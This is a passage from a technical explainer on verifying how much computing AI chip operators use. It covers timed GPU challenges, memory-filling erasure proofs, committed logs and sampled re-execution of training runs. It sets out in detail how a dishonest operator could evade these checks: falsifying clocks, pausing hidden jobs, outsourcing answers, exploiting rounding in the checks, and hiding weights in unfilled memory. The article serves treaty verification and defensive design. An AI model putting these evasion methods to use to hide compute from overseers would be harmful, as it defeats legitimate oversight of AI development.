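The two exponents on the left add up to 2^*T*, so a correct answer always passes, and the verifier doesn't have to repeat the long chain of squarings. One chain uses only a small part of a GPU, so Monfared and colleagues ran up to hundreds of chains at once. Solving times varied much less than those for hash searches and grew almost in proportion to *T*.

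**Matrix multiplication.** Multiplying large matrices accounts for over 90% of the arithmetic in large language models, and data-centre GPUs have special circuits for it called *tensor cores*. In this test, the GPU generates two matrices *A* and *B* from a seed, multiplies them to get *C*, and hashes the result. If the hash isn't below a set target, the GPU generates new matrices and tries again.

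The verifier checks the successful product with *Freivalds' method*, which compares *A*(*Bv*) with *Cv* for a random list *v* of zeros and ones. The two match if *C* is the correct product of *A* and *B*, but a wrong *C* fails at least half the time. After five rounds, the number that Monfared and colleagues used, a wrong product has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing. For matrices with 32,768 rows and columns, five rounds take about 1/2,000 of the arithmetic of the multiplication. Twenty rounds would reduce the chance to about one in a million and still take hundreds of times less arithmetic than the multiplication.

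Sending the product to a remote verifier could take longer than calculating it, because a product of this size has over a billion entries and takes up 4.3 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. So the operator could send a hash of the product by the deadline and the product itself afterwards, as long as the verifier reveals *v* only after receiving the hash.

**Memory residency.** The fourth test checks where data is stored, not how fast the chip can calculate. The verifier first fills part of the GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory packaged with the chip, with random data. At an unpredictable time it sends nonces, and the GPU must calculate a hash that depends on both the nonces and the stored data. If the operator has moved the data to the host's ordinary memory to make room for a model, the GPU has to fetch it over a much slower connection. To check the hash, the verifier needs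 its own copy of the data or answers it prepared in advance.

### Results with language models running alongside

Monfared and colleagues ran the hash and squaring tests on a T4, a small data-centre GPU from 2018 with 16 gigabytes of memory. The solving times of 1,000 hash searches on an otherwise idle chip followed the expected random distribution. They then repeated the test 300 times each with no language model on the chip, with TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters, about 2 gigabytes of memory), and with Qwen2.5-7B (7 billion parameters, about 9 gigabytes). TinyLlama delayed the answers moderately and Qwen2.5-7B delayed them more.

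For the squaring test, the researchers added a version of Llama 2 that occupied about 12 gigabytes. The models again changed the solving times, by amounts that depended on which circuits each model used. Squaring runs on the GPU's general-purpose cores, so a model that relies mainly on tensor cores may interfere with it less. Solving times in the matrix test, run on an H100, changed most with models that used the tensor cores heavily. Running both tests could therefore give a verifier a rough idea of the kind of work a chip was doing.

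The residency test on an H100, with 60 gigabytes of challenge data and 550 measurements, gave the clearest result. Responses took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the host's memory instead of HBM, and the two groups of response times were easy to tell apart. The difference remained detectable when the test ran remotely and when software had read through the data shortly beforehand.

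They then loaded language models alongside the 60 gigabytes of challenge data. Qwen2.5-72B, with 72 billion parameters, did not fit, so part of the challenge data moved to the host's memory and the answers became visibly slower. Smaller models caused less delay. An H100 normally has 80 gigabytes of HBM, which leaves about 20 for other uses, and the 7-billion-parameter model would fit comfortably in that space.

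These experiments show that the tests respond to other work on the same GPU, but not how often a verifier would reach the wrong conclusion. Monfared and colleagues leave formal thresholds for particular hardware, and rates of false positives and false negatives, to future work. Their main procedure accepts a chip if its average solving time is no longer than the expected time at the minimum permitted rate. This rule needs adjusting for hash searches, because over 20 searches a chip working at exactly that rate would fail about 47% of the time by chance. The statistical test in their appendix allows for this.

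The experiments also did not include any attempt to avoid detection. The language models kept running while the GPU worked on the puzzle, but an operator hiding activity would have good reason to pause them.

### Whose clock measured the answer

A time limit is only as reliable as the clock that measures it, and some of the times in this research come from equipment that a dishonest operator would control.

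| Time measured | Source of the reading | What a dishonest operator could do |
|---|---|---|
| SAGE's checksum | Host CPU | Slow the CPU's counter |
| Each round in Monfared and colleagues' main procedure | Verifier's timer | Exaggerate the network delay that the verifier subtracts |
| Hash and squaring tests in the experiments | Timing events in Nvidia's software, which the host collects | Report any figure |
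| Processing time in the residency test | Software on the GPU, returned with the answer | Report any figure |

SAGE is the most vulnerable to clock manipulation because its timing margins are small. The extra instruction lengthened the test by 3.6 milliseconds. Slowing the CPU's counter by 1%, which SGX doesn't fully prevent, would hide 4.9 milliseconds. A verifier outside the building could use its own clock, but ordinary variation in network delay could be larger than the difference it needs to detect.

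The procedure that Monfared and colleagues propose mostly gets this right. The verifier starts its timer before sending the challenge and stops it when the answer arrives. However, the verifier may then subtract an allowance for network delay, which it estimates from earlier messages. If the operator had delayed those messages by 200 milliseconds, every later answer would appear 200 milliseconds faster than it was. It would be safer to subtract nothing and accept a slightly looser time limit.

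The residency test records both the total time and the time the GPU spent processing, and uses the difference as a sign of where the data was. A verifier facing a hostile operator should ignore the GPU processing time. The total time is probably enough, because a gap of 350 milliseconds is much larger than the usual variation in network delay. But the gap should be smaller if the operator moves less of the data. If it shrinks in proportion, moving 6 of the 60 gigabytes would add only about 35 milliseconds, which a busy network could hide.

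### Faster answers than the verifier expects

The limit of *r* − *m* is valid only if *m* is the shortest possible time. If the verifier takes *m* from its own program and the operator has a faster one, the operator can use the time saved for other work.

The speed of a checksum on a GPU depends heavily on how well it is programmed. SAGE's hand-written machine code was about 230% faster than the same checksum compiled from Nvidia's higher-level assembly language. If a verifier based its deadline on the compiled version, an operator with the hand-written one could use the chip for other work more than half of the time. Ivanov and colleagues also assume that attackers can't exploit undocumented features of the GPU, which they consider the manufacturer's responsibility. They mention a method of proving that a checksum can't be calculated faster, but nobody had applied it to GPUs when they wrote.

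The operator can also change the chip's clock speed. If the chip runs 5% faster than the verifier assumes, almost 5% of its time is free for other work.

Strassen's method, known since 1969, is a shortcut for multiplying matrices. It splits each matrix into four blocks and needs seven block multiplications instead of eight. Using it once removes up to 12.5% of the work, though some extra additions offset part of that saving.

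Rounding appears to create a much bigger shortcut in the puzzle that Monfared and colleagues describe. Tensor cores round their results, so a correct product may not match the verifier's check exactly. They suggest accepting small differences or using exact modular arithmetic. If the verifier accepts small differences, an operator could multiply one pair of matrices, then repeatedly change the last digit of the final entry and hash each version until the hash fell below the target. The altered product would still be close enough to pass Freivalds' method, and the operator would have skipped nearly all of the multiplications. With exact arithmetic, the altered product would be wrong but would still pass five rounds 1 time in 32, so the verifier would also need more rounds.

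### Answers from other machines

A correct answer shows only that some machine had the capacity to calculate it. The operator may have sent the task to a chip that really was idle, so the challenged chip could continue undeclared work. Even a signature from the challenged chip wouldn't rule this out, because a chip can sign a result that another one calculated.

Monfared and colleagues make outsourcing to other kinds of hardware difficult by using tasks that need a lot of memory, tensor cores or many parallel threads, which ordinary CPUs lack. They also propose a fingerprint based on small rounding differences between GPU models. It can distinguish an H100 from a different model but not from another H100. They consider outsourcing to an identical GPU acceptable, but it isn't acceptable for verifying a compute report, because the operator may own thousands of identical GPUs.

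Network delay helps reveal that another chip did the task only if the task is short. SAGE accepts answers that take up to 2.3 milliseconds longer than the average. A message between two servers in the same data centre normally takes much less than that, so a spare A100 elsewhere in the building could answer in time. Ivanov and colleagues suggest shortening the task until the margin is smaller than the network delay. Each test would then cover a shorter period of the chip's activity, and a faster GPU could still make up for the delay.

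The number of challenges the verifier sends at once matters more. Suppose it gives every chip in the example cluster a half-second task once an hour, at staggered times. That adds up to 5,000 seconds of work an hour, which two spare chips could do on behalf of all 10,000. If the verifier instead challenges all 10,000 chips at the same moment with different nonces, the operator needs the free capacity of 10,000 chips. The verifier still can't tell which chips answered, but it knows how much capacity was free.

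Undeclared chips can distort this total. If the operator has 250 H100s that the verifier doesn't know about, it can use them to run the tasks meant for 250 declared chips while those chips do other work. A simultaneous challenge therefore limits the use of declared chips only if the verifier has other evidence of how many chips the operator has.

### Pausing when the challenge arrives

To keep hash searches unpredictable, the verifier should issue each new random string only after receiving the previous solution. Otherwise, the operator could work on later puzzles early and save the results.

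Random timing is meant to prevent the operator from clearing the chip just before a test, but the operator can still clear it once the challenge arrives. It can pause the undeclared job, use the whole chip to solve the puzzle correctly and promptly, and then resume the job. A puzzle that tests only calculation therefore gives very little evidence of what the chip was doing a second earlier.

The residency test is better in this respect, since pausing a job doesn't bring the challenge data back into HBM. Fetching it takes time, and the test measures that delay.

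Pausing is also more disruptive for a large training run, in which thousands of chips regularly wait for one another's results. Suppose an undeclared run uses 1,000 chips, and each one receives a half-second challenge at a random time every hour. If the whole run has to stop whenever one chip is answering, it loses about 13% of its time. Challenging all the chips simultaneously would stop it for only half a second an hour. Separate challenges therefore disrupt a large run more, but simultaneous ones prevent a few spare chips from answering for the rest. The verifier could alternate between the two unpredictably.

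### What a slow answer means

A prompt answer is fairly simple to interpret, but a slow one could have many causes. The chip may have been running undeclared work or a declared job, it may have slowed down to avoid overheating, or the network may have been congested. The contention experiments show that other work delays the answers, but a verifier can't tell from the delay whether the operator declared that work.

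Slow answers are most informative for chips that the operator has declared idle, because no legitimate job could explain the delay. But at SAGE's estimated false alarm rate of 0.5%, testing 10,000 honest chips once would still produce about 50 false alarms, and testing them every hour for 30 days would produce about 36,000. Repeating each failed test would reduce the monthly total to about 180 if the failures were independent. A chip with a broken fan would keep failing, however, so the verifier would still need someone to inspect it.

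### The cost of testing all the time

A timed task rules out other work only by occupying the chip. To be sure that a chip did nothing undeclared for an hour, the verifier would have to keep it fully occupied for that hour, which would also prevent it from doing declared work. If the chips would otherwise be idle, the operator loses only electricity, but the amount is considerable. An H100 can draw up to 700 watts, so keeping 10,000 of them busy for 36 hours would take about 250 megawatt-hours.

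Less frequent tests take up less chip time but leave gaps. A half-second task every minute would use 0.8% of the cluster's time, or 60,000 chip-hours over 30 days, and leave the other 59.5 seconds of each minute untested.

Monfared and colleagues measured the tests' overheads over ten minutes while language models ran continuously. The hash, squaring and matrix tests ran all the time and noticeably increased power and memory use. The hash and squaring tests also reduced how many tokens the models produced per second. The residency test ran at random intervals and had a negligible effect on power and speed, but it occupies 60 gigabytes of memory, three quarters of what an H100 normally has. A large declared model would have to fit into the rest or spread over more chips, so the test suits idle chips much better than working ones.

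The researchers drew each waiting time uniformly at random from 0 to 120 seconds. This guarantees that no gap lasts more than two minutes, but it makes the period just after a challenge relatively safe for a cheater. In that period, the chance that the next challenge arrives within 10 seconds is 8%. With exponentially distributed waits of the same average length, it would be 15% no matter how long ago the last challenge was. Monfared and colleagues found no practical advantage in exponential waits, but such waits do seem to have one against an operator that times its evasion.

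*ERASMUS* (2018) addresses the same problem for small unattended devices. It points out that checks on demand leave periods unmonitored and can require heavy computation at a bad time. It instead has the device measure its own software regularly and store the results for the verifier to collect. This requires a component whose measurements the owner can't falsify, so the method depends on the trusted hardware that timed tasks were supposed to avoid.

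Useful work could also serve as the test. Monfared and colleagues cite research suggesting that ordinary matrix multiplication can double as proof of work with negligible overhead for the prover. Declared training could then produce evidence of how much computing it used, without diverting any capacity to puzzles. But the proofs would establish only a minimum for the computing that took place, so an operator trying to stay below a legal threshold could under-report by withholding some of them.

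## Filling memory to rule out undeclared work

An operator can pass a timed task by pausing an undeclared job and resuming it afterwards, but it has to store the job's data while the task runs. The weights of a model with 100 billion parameters take up 200 gigabytes at two bytes each, and the extra values that training software keeps for each parameter bring the total to well over a terabyte. If the verifier's data fills every place where the operator could store the job's data, the operator can't pass the test without losing the job.

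The verifier has to use random data because it is *incompressible*, meaning that no program can reliably store it in less space. If a chip with 80 gigabytes of memory can return any part of 79 gigabytes of random data on demand, it has at most 1 gigabyte left for anything else. That is enough for the weights of a model with about half a billion parameters, whereas the 60-gigabyte residency test left room for a model with 7 billion.

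Filling a machine's memory limits what else it can store, but not how many operations it can perform. It would prevent the machine from training a large model, because the chips need the model's weights at every step, but a hash search needs little memory and could still run in the last free gigabyte.

### Fill, query, deadline, release

Security researchers call this method a *proof of secure erasure*, and developed it to clear malware from small devices. The survey *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) dates the first software-based protocol to 2010 and credits it to Perito and Tsudik. Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024), in *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, prove the security of a simple version. With a last step added for a machine that goes back to work, it runs like this:

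1. The verifier sends enough random data to fill the machine's memory, divided into numbered blocks, and the machine stores it.
2. The verifier picks a block number at random and asks for that block. The machine only has to look it up.
3. The verifier compares the reply with its own copy, and rejects the proof if the reply is wrong or late. It then asks for another random block, and so on for *r* rounds.
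4. The verifier releases the machine, and the operator may overwrite the random data.

If the operator has thrown away a fraction *f* of the blocks, each query has a chance *f* of hitting a missing one, so:

chance of passing all rounds ≈ (1 − *f*)^*r*

An operator that frees 1% of the memory passes 300 queries about 5% of the time, and 1,400 queries about once in a million. Bursuc and colleagues prove a slightly weaker bound, because it also has to cover an operator that discards a few bits from every block. Under this bound, with 32-byte blocks, reaching the 5% level takes about 490 queries instead of 300, or about half a second even at a millisecond per query.

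Filling the memory takes nearly all of the time, but most of the difficulty comes from the deadline, because another device could store the data and answer for the machine. According to the survey, every software-based protocol up to 2019 assumed that the machine was isolated during the test. In practice, isolating it means jamming its communications or putting it in a metal cage.

Bursuc and colleagues relax this assumption with distance bounding. In their model, a helper may have unlimited memory and computing power and may send the machine any data between rounds, but it must be too far away to receive a question and return the answer before the deadline. This is realistic for a small device with an attacker across town, but less so in a data centre, where the obvious helper is the server in the next rack.

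### Response-time domains

Cankaya uses the term *response-time domain* for a set of memory locations whose response times are too similar for a probe to tell them apart. A server reads its own main memory in roughly 70 to 200 nanoseconds. Fetching data from another server over a fast data-centre network takes 1,000 to 2,000 nanoseconds, and even one of the fastest solid-state drives takes about 3,000 nanoseconds on average.

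Whether a verifier can detect these differences depends on where it puts the probe. At the server's own network connection, the timing noise is tens to low hundreds of nanoseconds if the software bypasses the operating system. Cankaya calculates that the delay of a fetch from another server would be about ten times this noise. A verifier outside the building, where delays vary by much more than 2 microseconds, would have to treat the memory of all the servers as one domain.

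The calculation is plausible, but when Cankaya wrote it, he knew of no test in which a probe on a data-centre network had distinguished one server's memory from another's. He lists a paper called "Computational accounting" as forthcoming. In its design, an outside auditor fills all of a machine's memory and caches over the network and queries random positions under a deadline.

A verifier that can't separate two servers has to fill both at once. Otherwise the operator could move a hidden model to the second server while the verifier fills the first, then move it back. With a deadline of 1 millisecond, the group of machines to fill together could even extend beyond the site, since a signal can travel 100 kilometres through fibre and back in that time. The alternative is to physically disconnect the group being filled from everything else.

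### Probes beside the memory

Earlier systems avoided the problem by putting the probe next to the memory. Jakobsson and Johansson's *memory-printing* (2010) looks for malware by filling a device's free working memory with pseudo-random data in a scattered order. Malware that stays active must then use flash storage, which causes a detectable delay. Cankaya notes that network delays vary too much for an external base station to time this reliably, so a SIM card inside the device is the better probe. Doku and Dinda (2025) object in *TRUSTCHECKPOINTS* that memory-printing gives no formal limit on what an attacker could hide and no formal measure of confidence in the result.

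Their own algorithm, MULTIPASS, treats the contents of memory as the coefficients of a polynomial. The device combines each word of memory *v*ᵢ with a random value *s*ᵢ and calculates:

sum of (*v*ᵢ XOR *s*ᵢ) × *x*^*i* (mod *p*)

XOR flips the bits of *v*ᵢ wherever *s*ᵢ has a 1, *x* is a random number from the verifier, and *p* is a prime. The device visits the words in a pseudo-random order and repeats the scan hundreds of times with new random values. The scan also covers the program that performs it. If malware has displaced part of the memory, the attacker has to fetch the original contents from slower storage on every pass, and the delays add up:

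extra time ≥ passes × displaced data ÷ speed of the slower storage

Doku and Dinda tested this on a small ARM computer, with a separate microcontroller timing the replies over a serial cable. Checking 192 kilobytes of on-chip memory took about 10 seconds and 500 passes. They report that this was enough to detect a single added instruction, with almost no missed attacks and few false alarms.

This is much finer than a compute verifier needs, but the memory it covers is only about 1/400,000 of an H100's. The guarantees also depend on a fixed clock speed, quiet peripherals, a baseline measured on a trusted device, and an attacker who can change software but not hardware. An operator that owns the machine can change its hardware, and could run it faster than the baseline to make up for the time spent on extra fetches.

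### Filling a data-centre server

The amount of data needed to fill memory becomes a problem at the scale of AI hardware. *Memory Wipes*, written by samdorey for the engineering company Amodo Design, estimates that a rack of Nvidia's GB200 systems has about 500 terabytes of memory and storage to fill. Sending that much random data over a 400-gigabit link would take two to three hours.

Amodo therefore uses another protocol from Bursuc and colleagues, in which the verifier sends only a short seed and the machine generates the data to fill its memory. Because the seed is enough to regenerate the data, a cheating operator could keep only the seed and recalculate each block when the verifier asks for it. The protocol has to ensure that this recalculation would miss the deadline.

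It does so by making each block depend on earlier ones. The blocks, called *labels*, form a graph, and the machine calculates the label of node *n* by hashing *n* together with the labels of its parents:

*L*(*n*) = *H*(*n*, *L*(*p*₁), ..., *L*(*p*ₖ))

The graph is *depth-robust*, which means that long chains remain even after someone removes many of its nodes. A cheater who has discarded labels will therefore sometimes have to work through a long chain of hashes to recover one. The machine stores only labels that are expensive to recover and discards the rest. If *q* is the number of hashes the operator can compute before the deadline and γ the smallest number it needs to recover a stored label, the proof is sound as long as:

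*q* < γ

Amodo assumed a deadline of 1 millisecond. Its processor computed 40.9 million hashes a second, so *q* was 40,900, and the graph for main memory had a γ of 65,536. The margin between the two looks thin against a hostile operator, because hardware 1.6 times as fast would overcome it. A probe closer to the server could allow a shorter deadline and so leave the operator time for fewer hashes. Amodo also used different hash functions for the GPU's memory and the CPU's, each suited to its processor, so that an operator could not easily use one processor to cheat on behalf of the other.

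Discarding labels wastes computation. To fill 130 gibibytes (140 gigabytes) from a single graph, the machine would have to calculate over 2,000 times as many labels as it kept. Dividing the memory into chunks and using a small graph for each reduces this waste considerably.

| What the machine fills | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 130 GiB of memory from one large graph | 61 hours | Calculated from the measured hash rate |
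| All volatile memory in a GB200 tray, in chunks | 43 minutes | Scaled up from tests on an H200 server |
| One 1-terabyte solid-state drive | 1 hour 35 minutes | Measured |
| 15 terabytes of drives in a GB200 system | Over 24 hours | Scaled up from the single drive |

These figures are corrected, because Amodo's first published version left out part of the rule about which labels are safe to store. They agree with Cankaya's estimate for a *pod*, a group of connected AI servers: tens of minutes for its *volatile* memory, which loses its contents without power, and hours for its drives.

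Drives sustain slower write speeds than their ratings because manufacturers quote speeds for short bursts. Amodo's drive was rated at 4,000 megabytes a second, but slowed to between 70 and 180 mebibytes a second after about 12 gibibytes. samdorey suggests writing to several drives in parallel, or designing data centres that keep storage away from the compute trays so that a routine wipe can skip it.

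### What remains unfilled

A machine can't overwrite the program doing the filling, so some memory stays unfilled. On a Raspberry Pi, a credit-card-sized computer with 2 gigabytes of memory, Amodo filled more than 1,900 megabytes and all of an attached drive after stripping down the operating system as far as possible. For larger systems, samdorey expects the unfilled part to be under 1 gibibyte, though the space that GPU drivers need still requires work.

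One gibibyte is a tiny share of an AI server's memory, but the example cluster would have 1,250 eight-chip servers. Using 160 megabytes on each server, about 15% of a gibibyte, the cluster could store the weights of a 100-billion-parameter model. Random queries cover only the filled memory, so they would never reveal this. The verifier would also have to check the leftover memory against a known copy, as MULTIPASS does with its own program.

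Moving the model elsewhere would be even easier. A 400-gigabit link can carry 200 gigabytes of weights off a machine in four seconds, while filling the machine's memory takes 43 minutes, so starting without warning doesn't help much. The verifier has to cut or monitor the links before the filling begins, for example with network taps, which could also serve as probes. Network switches have their own memory, and samdorey lists wiping it as an open problem.

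### Keeping an idle machine full

Random queries show that memory was full while the verifier was making them. To show that a machine stayed idle all day, the verifier can use a *memory-exhaustion protocol*. In the simplest version, it fills 99% of the memory with random data in the morning and asks for all of the data back in the evening. If the machine had nowhere else to keep the data, the operator had only 1% of the memory to work with during the day.

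Such a protocol should catch a forbidden computation with at least 99% probability and never flag an honest operator. Apart from a fixed overhead at the start, it should at most double the time or memory that permitted work needs. For an idle machine, "forbidden" means roughly any computation that needs more than the 1% of memory left free.

"Roughly" is necessary because a program can borrow occupied memory as long as it restores the contents before anyone checks. Computer scientists call this *catalytic computation*. It probably adds little for AI work, but the protocol does not guarantee that.

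Sending the data both ways is slow, so a timed version uses seeds. The machine first expands one seed into a string that fills its memory, using a deliberately slow method. The verifier then keeps sending fresh seeds. The machine quickly expands each one into a second string of the same length, counts the positions where both strings have a 1, and returns whether the count is odd or even. Each answer depends on the whole memory, and the verifier allows twice the time an honest machine needs. An operator that has discarded part of the slow string can't rebuild it in time. A guess is right half the time, so the verifier needs about 20 correct answers, as in distance bounding. If the verifier sends seeds without a break, the machine also has little time for other work.

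On a real server, the operator could keep part of the string in the host's memory and fetch it for each answer. An H100 needs about 25 milliseconds just to read its 80 gigabytes of memory once, so a deadline of twice that leaves 25 milliseconds to spare. Its link to the host runs at 64 gigabytes a second, so the operator could bring in 1.6 gigabytes in that time, or 2% of the memory. Expanding the seeds makes an honest answer take longer, so a deadline of twice the honest time would leave more slack. The operator could also let the CPU calculate some of the answers. This would be harder if the task were a matrix multiplication instead of a simple count, because GPUs have a much larger advantage over CPUs in matrix multiplication. Nobody appears to have tried the protocol on an H100.

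Machines doing approved work are harder to cover than idle ones, because the protocol would have to keep the memory full of noise while the work runs in it. In principle, the verifier could scramble the machine's memory with a secret reversible code and give the operator a program that unscrambles a small block, carries out one step of the approved work and scrambles the result again. At the end, the operator would return the contents of the memory with a short proof that every step was correct.

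However, the operator has the program and must not be able to extract the secret code from it. This requires *program obfuscation*, which makes a program unreadable without changing what it does. Cryptographers have proved that the ideal form of obfuscation is impossible for programs in general. A weaker form exists in theory, but it would slow the work down enormously, and it is only conjectured to be sufficient here. For now, a verifier can fill only the memory that approved work leaves free. It can also challenge the operator to return random parts of the model the operator claims to have loaded. Cankaya treats this as the other use of memory challenges.

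### When filling memory is worth the downtime

A verifier that wants chips to be idle can ask the operator to switch them off. Large data centres use so much power and cooling that inspectors would notice if the chips were still running. Cutting the power also empties volatile memory within minutes, without the graphs or deadlines that a memory-exhaustion protocol uses. If two states want the chips to run only a particular model, they could put them in a third country and have a technician from each state set up every server together. As long as the verifier can send people, both options are simpler than such a protocol and rely on fewer untested assumptions.

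Filling memory makes more sense for chips that have to stay in service, under an agreement that allows them to run approved models but not to train new ones. Training changes a model gradually over weeks. Each wipe would destroy the changes held in the machines and force the operator to reload an approved model, so a hidden training run could continue only by sending its progress out through links that the verifier monitors. If a cluster needed 43 minutes per wipe, a daily wipe would take 3% of its time and a weekly one 0.4%. Wiping the drives as well would take a full day, so even a weekly wipe would take a seventh of the cluster's time. Frequent wipes are therefore practical only if the drives are elsewhere.

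A single wipe could also help verify an ordinary compute report. If the operator of the example cluster had secretly started training 36 hours early, a wipe at the declared start would erase that early progress from the chips. The wipe would take about 7,200 chip-hours, or 0.1% of the run. The operator would then have to load its 17 trillion tokens of training data, which take up tens of terabytes. It could try to hide the weights from the early start in that data, since their 200 gigabytes would be less than 1% of the total. To prevent this, the verifier would need a commitment to everything the operator loads after the wipe and a way to check samples of it.

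## Committed logs and sampled re-execution

A commitment to everything the operator loads after a wipe is a kind of log. A verifier needs the log to be *unaltered* (nobody has changed it since the operator wrote it), *true* (its entries describe what happened) and *complete* (it leaves nothing out). If the operator trains for 36 hours but records the chips as idle, its log is false even if nobody changes it afterward. A log that omits 250 chips is incomplete, even if every entry is true.

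### What hashes secure

The simplest commitment to a growing log is a *hash chain*, in which each hash covers the newest entry and the hash before it:

*c*₁ = H(entry 1)

*c*₂ = H(*c*₁, entry 2)

*c*₃ = H(*c*₂, entry 3)

Suppose the operator sends *c*₃ to the verifier and later changes entry 2. This changes *c*₂ and therefore *c*₃, which no longer matches the value the verifier received. One short hash thus commits the operator to the content and order of all three entries. But to check entry 2, the verifier also has to see entry 3, and in a long log, every later entry.

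A *Merkle tree* avoids this by hashing the entries in pairs. With four entries, whose own hashes are *h*₁ to *h*₄:

left = H(*h*₁, *h*₂)

right = H(*h*₃, *h*₄)

root = H(left, right)

The operator sends only the root. To reveal entry 3 later, it hands over the entry, *h*₄ and "left". The verifier calculates *h*₃, then "right", then the root, and compares the result with the root it already has. It never sees the other three entries. The example cluster's 7.2 million hourly records would form a tree with 23 levels, so 23 hashes (736 bytes) are enough to connect any record to the root.

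Both structures show only that the log is unaltered. If entry 3 lists the chips as idle while they were training, the check still succeeds. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, warn that a developer could fabricate consistent commitments for calculations that never took place. Hashes also can't reveal chips or runs that the operator never entered.

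### Shavit's design

The idea of combining committed records with spot checks on AI chips goes back to Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a language model from 2022). The design works as follows:

1. At random times, firmware on each chip pauses it briefly and copies the model weights in its memory to the owner's storage. The firmware hashes the copy and keeps the hash where only firmware can write, or signs it and sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.
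2. For every training run, the owner keeps a *training transcript*. It contains the settings, the training data in order of use, and *checkpoints*, which are saved copies of the model from different stages of training.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random from a register of who owns which chip. They confirm each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes.
4. For each hash, the owner must produce the weights behind it and the transcript of a declared run that leads to them. The verifier tests the transcript by repeating parts of the training.

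A snapshot of the weights can serve as a fingerprint of a training run because training is nearly deterministic. The same settings and the same data in the same order give almost the same weights, and a different run is very unlikely to produce the same millions or billions of values. The snapshots must be taken at random times, because otherwise the owner could load other weights just before each one.

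An undeclared run would leave hashes that match no declared transcript, so the evidence that the log is complete comes from the chips rather than from the owner's list of runs.

Shavit also calculates how many chips the inspectors need to examine. Suppose a hidden run needs *H* FLOP and lasts *T* days, each chip can perform *a* FLOP a day, and the owner has *C* chips. The run then needs at least *H*/(*aT*) of them. If each chip takes *f* snapshots a day on average, the chance that it takes at least one during the run is 1 − e^(−*fT*). For inspections once every *T* days, the number of chips *s* that gives a probability *p* of finding a snapshot from the run is:

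*s* ≥ log(1 − *p*) / log(1 − (*H*/(*aTC*)) × (1 − e^(−*fT*)))

Shavit assumes one snapshot every ten days, a 90% chance of detection, and chips that perform 10^15 operations a second. An owner of 100,000 such chips would need at least 3,858 of them to perform 10^25 FLOP in 30 days. The formula then gives 62 inspections a month, or about 750 a year. For ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast, Shavit calculates 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

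These numbers apply to runs that reach twice the threshold. Snapshots from the first 10^25 FLOP can't show that a run crossed the threshold, because the owner could have stopped there. The example run is above the European threshold only for its last 18 hours, but it uses all 10,000 chips. Each chip has about a 7% chance of taking a snapshot in those hours, so inspecting 31 chips would give a 90% chance of finding at least one such snapshot.

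The design depends heavily on the firmware. The chips must not be able to run any version without logging, including older versions that the manufacturer once signed. The firmware must find the weights in memory, though every training program arranges memory differently. It should also distinguish AI training from work such as climate modelling, and Shavit knows of no straightforward way to do this. Some chips would therefore stay exempt, and the owner could use them for a hidden training run.

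The register has to follow every chip from the factory to its current owner. Shavit considered this feasible because fewer than two dozen factories could make such chips in 2023. But hundreds of thousands of chips were already in use by then, and many lacked the necessary security features.

### Running an entry again

Re-execution tests whether an entry is true. After the operator has committed to the log, the verifier picks an entry and the operator reveals its inputs, code and settings. The verifier then repeats the calculation on hardware that the operator can't influence and compares the result with the recorded one.

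For training, an entry can be the segment between two checkpoints. The verifier reruns the training from the earlier checkpoint on the recorded data and checks whether this produces the later one. This approach comes from *proof of learning*, a 2021 method by Jia and colleagues for helping developers prove that they had trained a model.

An operator that wants to report 28.5 days of training instead of 30 can't delete 36 hours from the middle of such a log, because each segment has to start with the weights the previous one ended with. But it could disguise 37 hours of training as one of the 684 hourly segments, listing only an hour's worth of data. Re-running that segment would expose the lie, but a verifier that re-runs 59 segments at random has only a 9% chance of choosing it. If the operator spreads the missing work over 34 segments, the same 59 checks have a 95% chance of finding at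 least one. To catch work hidden in just a few segments, the verifier should also re-run the segments in which the weights changed most.

Re-running 59 of the 684 segments takes about 9% of the declared run's compute. With a checkpoint every minute, re-running 59 segments would take only 0.14%, but the checkpoints of a 100-billion-parameter model would fill more than 40 petabytes.

A false transcript might also pass the test. For example, the owner could report one long run as several short ones, each below a legal threshold. The owner would claim that each short run started from fresh weights, when it really started from the final weights of the previous one. Shavit suggests requiring every run to start from weights that a public procedure generates from a short seed, so that the verifier can generate them too.

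The owner could also commit to the data and settings before training. To cheat, it would then have to choose a false transcript before knowing which weights the chips would record. Committing in advance doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the model produces much of its training data during training. Researchers have fooled the original proof-of-learning check with fabricated transcripts, and Shavit leaves a provably secure version to future work.

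Operators won't want to hand over their data and weights, so Shavit proposes a small cluster that both sides trust, with no outside connections. The operator loads the data and weights there, both sides check them against the earlier hashes, and only the verdict leaves the cluster.

### Why an honest repeat can give a different answer

Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. Take a machine that keeps three significant digits:

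(100 + 0.4) + 0.4 = 100

100 + (0.4 + 0.4) = 101

In the first line, the machine rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice. In the second, it adds the small numbers first, gets 0.8, and rounds 100.8 up to 101.

A GPU adds thousands of products, many in parallel, to calculate one entry of a matrix. Even a faithful re-run gives slightly different numbers if it adds them in another order, and in training the differences grow from step to step. Verifiers have therefore usually accepted approximate matches.

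Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, shows that this is mostly unnecessary for inference. He ran language models on rented Nvidia GPUs with unmodified versions of two widely used programs, vLLM and Hugging Face Transformers. Repeated runs gave identical bits as long as the GPU model, the software, the number format and the division of work between GPUs stayed the same. In one test, he ran the same model ten times on each of seven GPU products and found no variation within any product.

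The exceptions were some models with weights compressed to whole numbers, such as Kimi K2 Thinking. Their software let different parts of the GPU add to a shared total in whatever order they finished, which varies unpredictably. Using a different routine removed the variation for a smaller model with the same problem.

To reproduce an output, the verifier needs to know five things:

- the GPU model
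- the exact weights
- how the operator divided the model between GPUs
- the software versions
- the *batch size*, which is the number of requests the GPU processed together

Only the batch size changes while the system is running, so the operator needs to record just one extra integer each time the model runs.

A verifier may not own the same GPUs, so Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates their rounding on an ordinary CPU. He tested it on Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters. The program matched every intermediate value in the feed-forward block, one of the two main parts of a model layer, on four types of GPU (the A100, H100, L40 and L40S). It also matched all 71 million values in a test of attention, the other main part, on an A100. A complete pass through the model on an A100 matched too.

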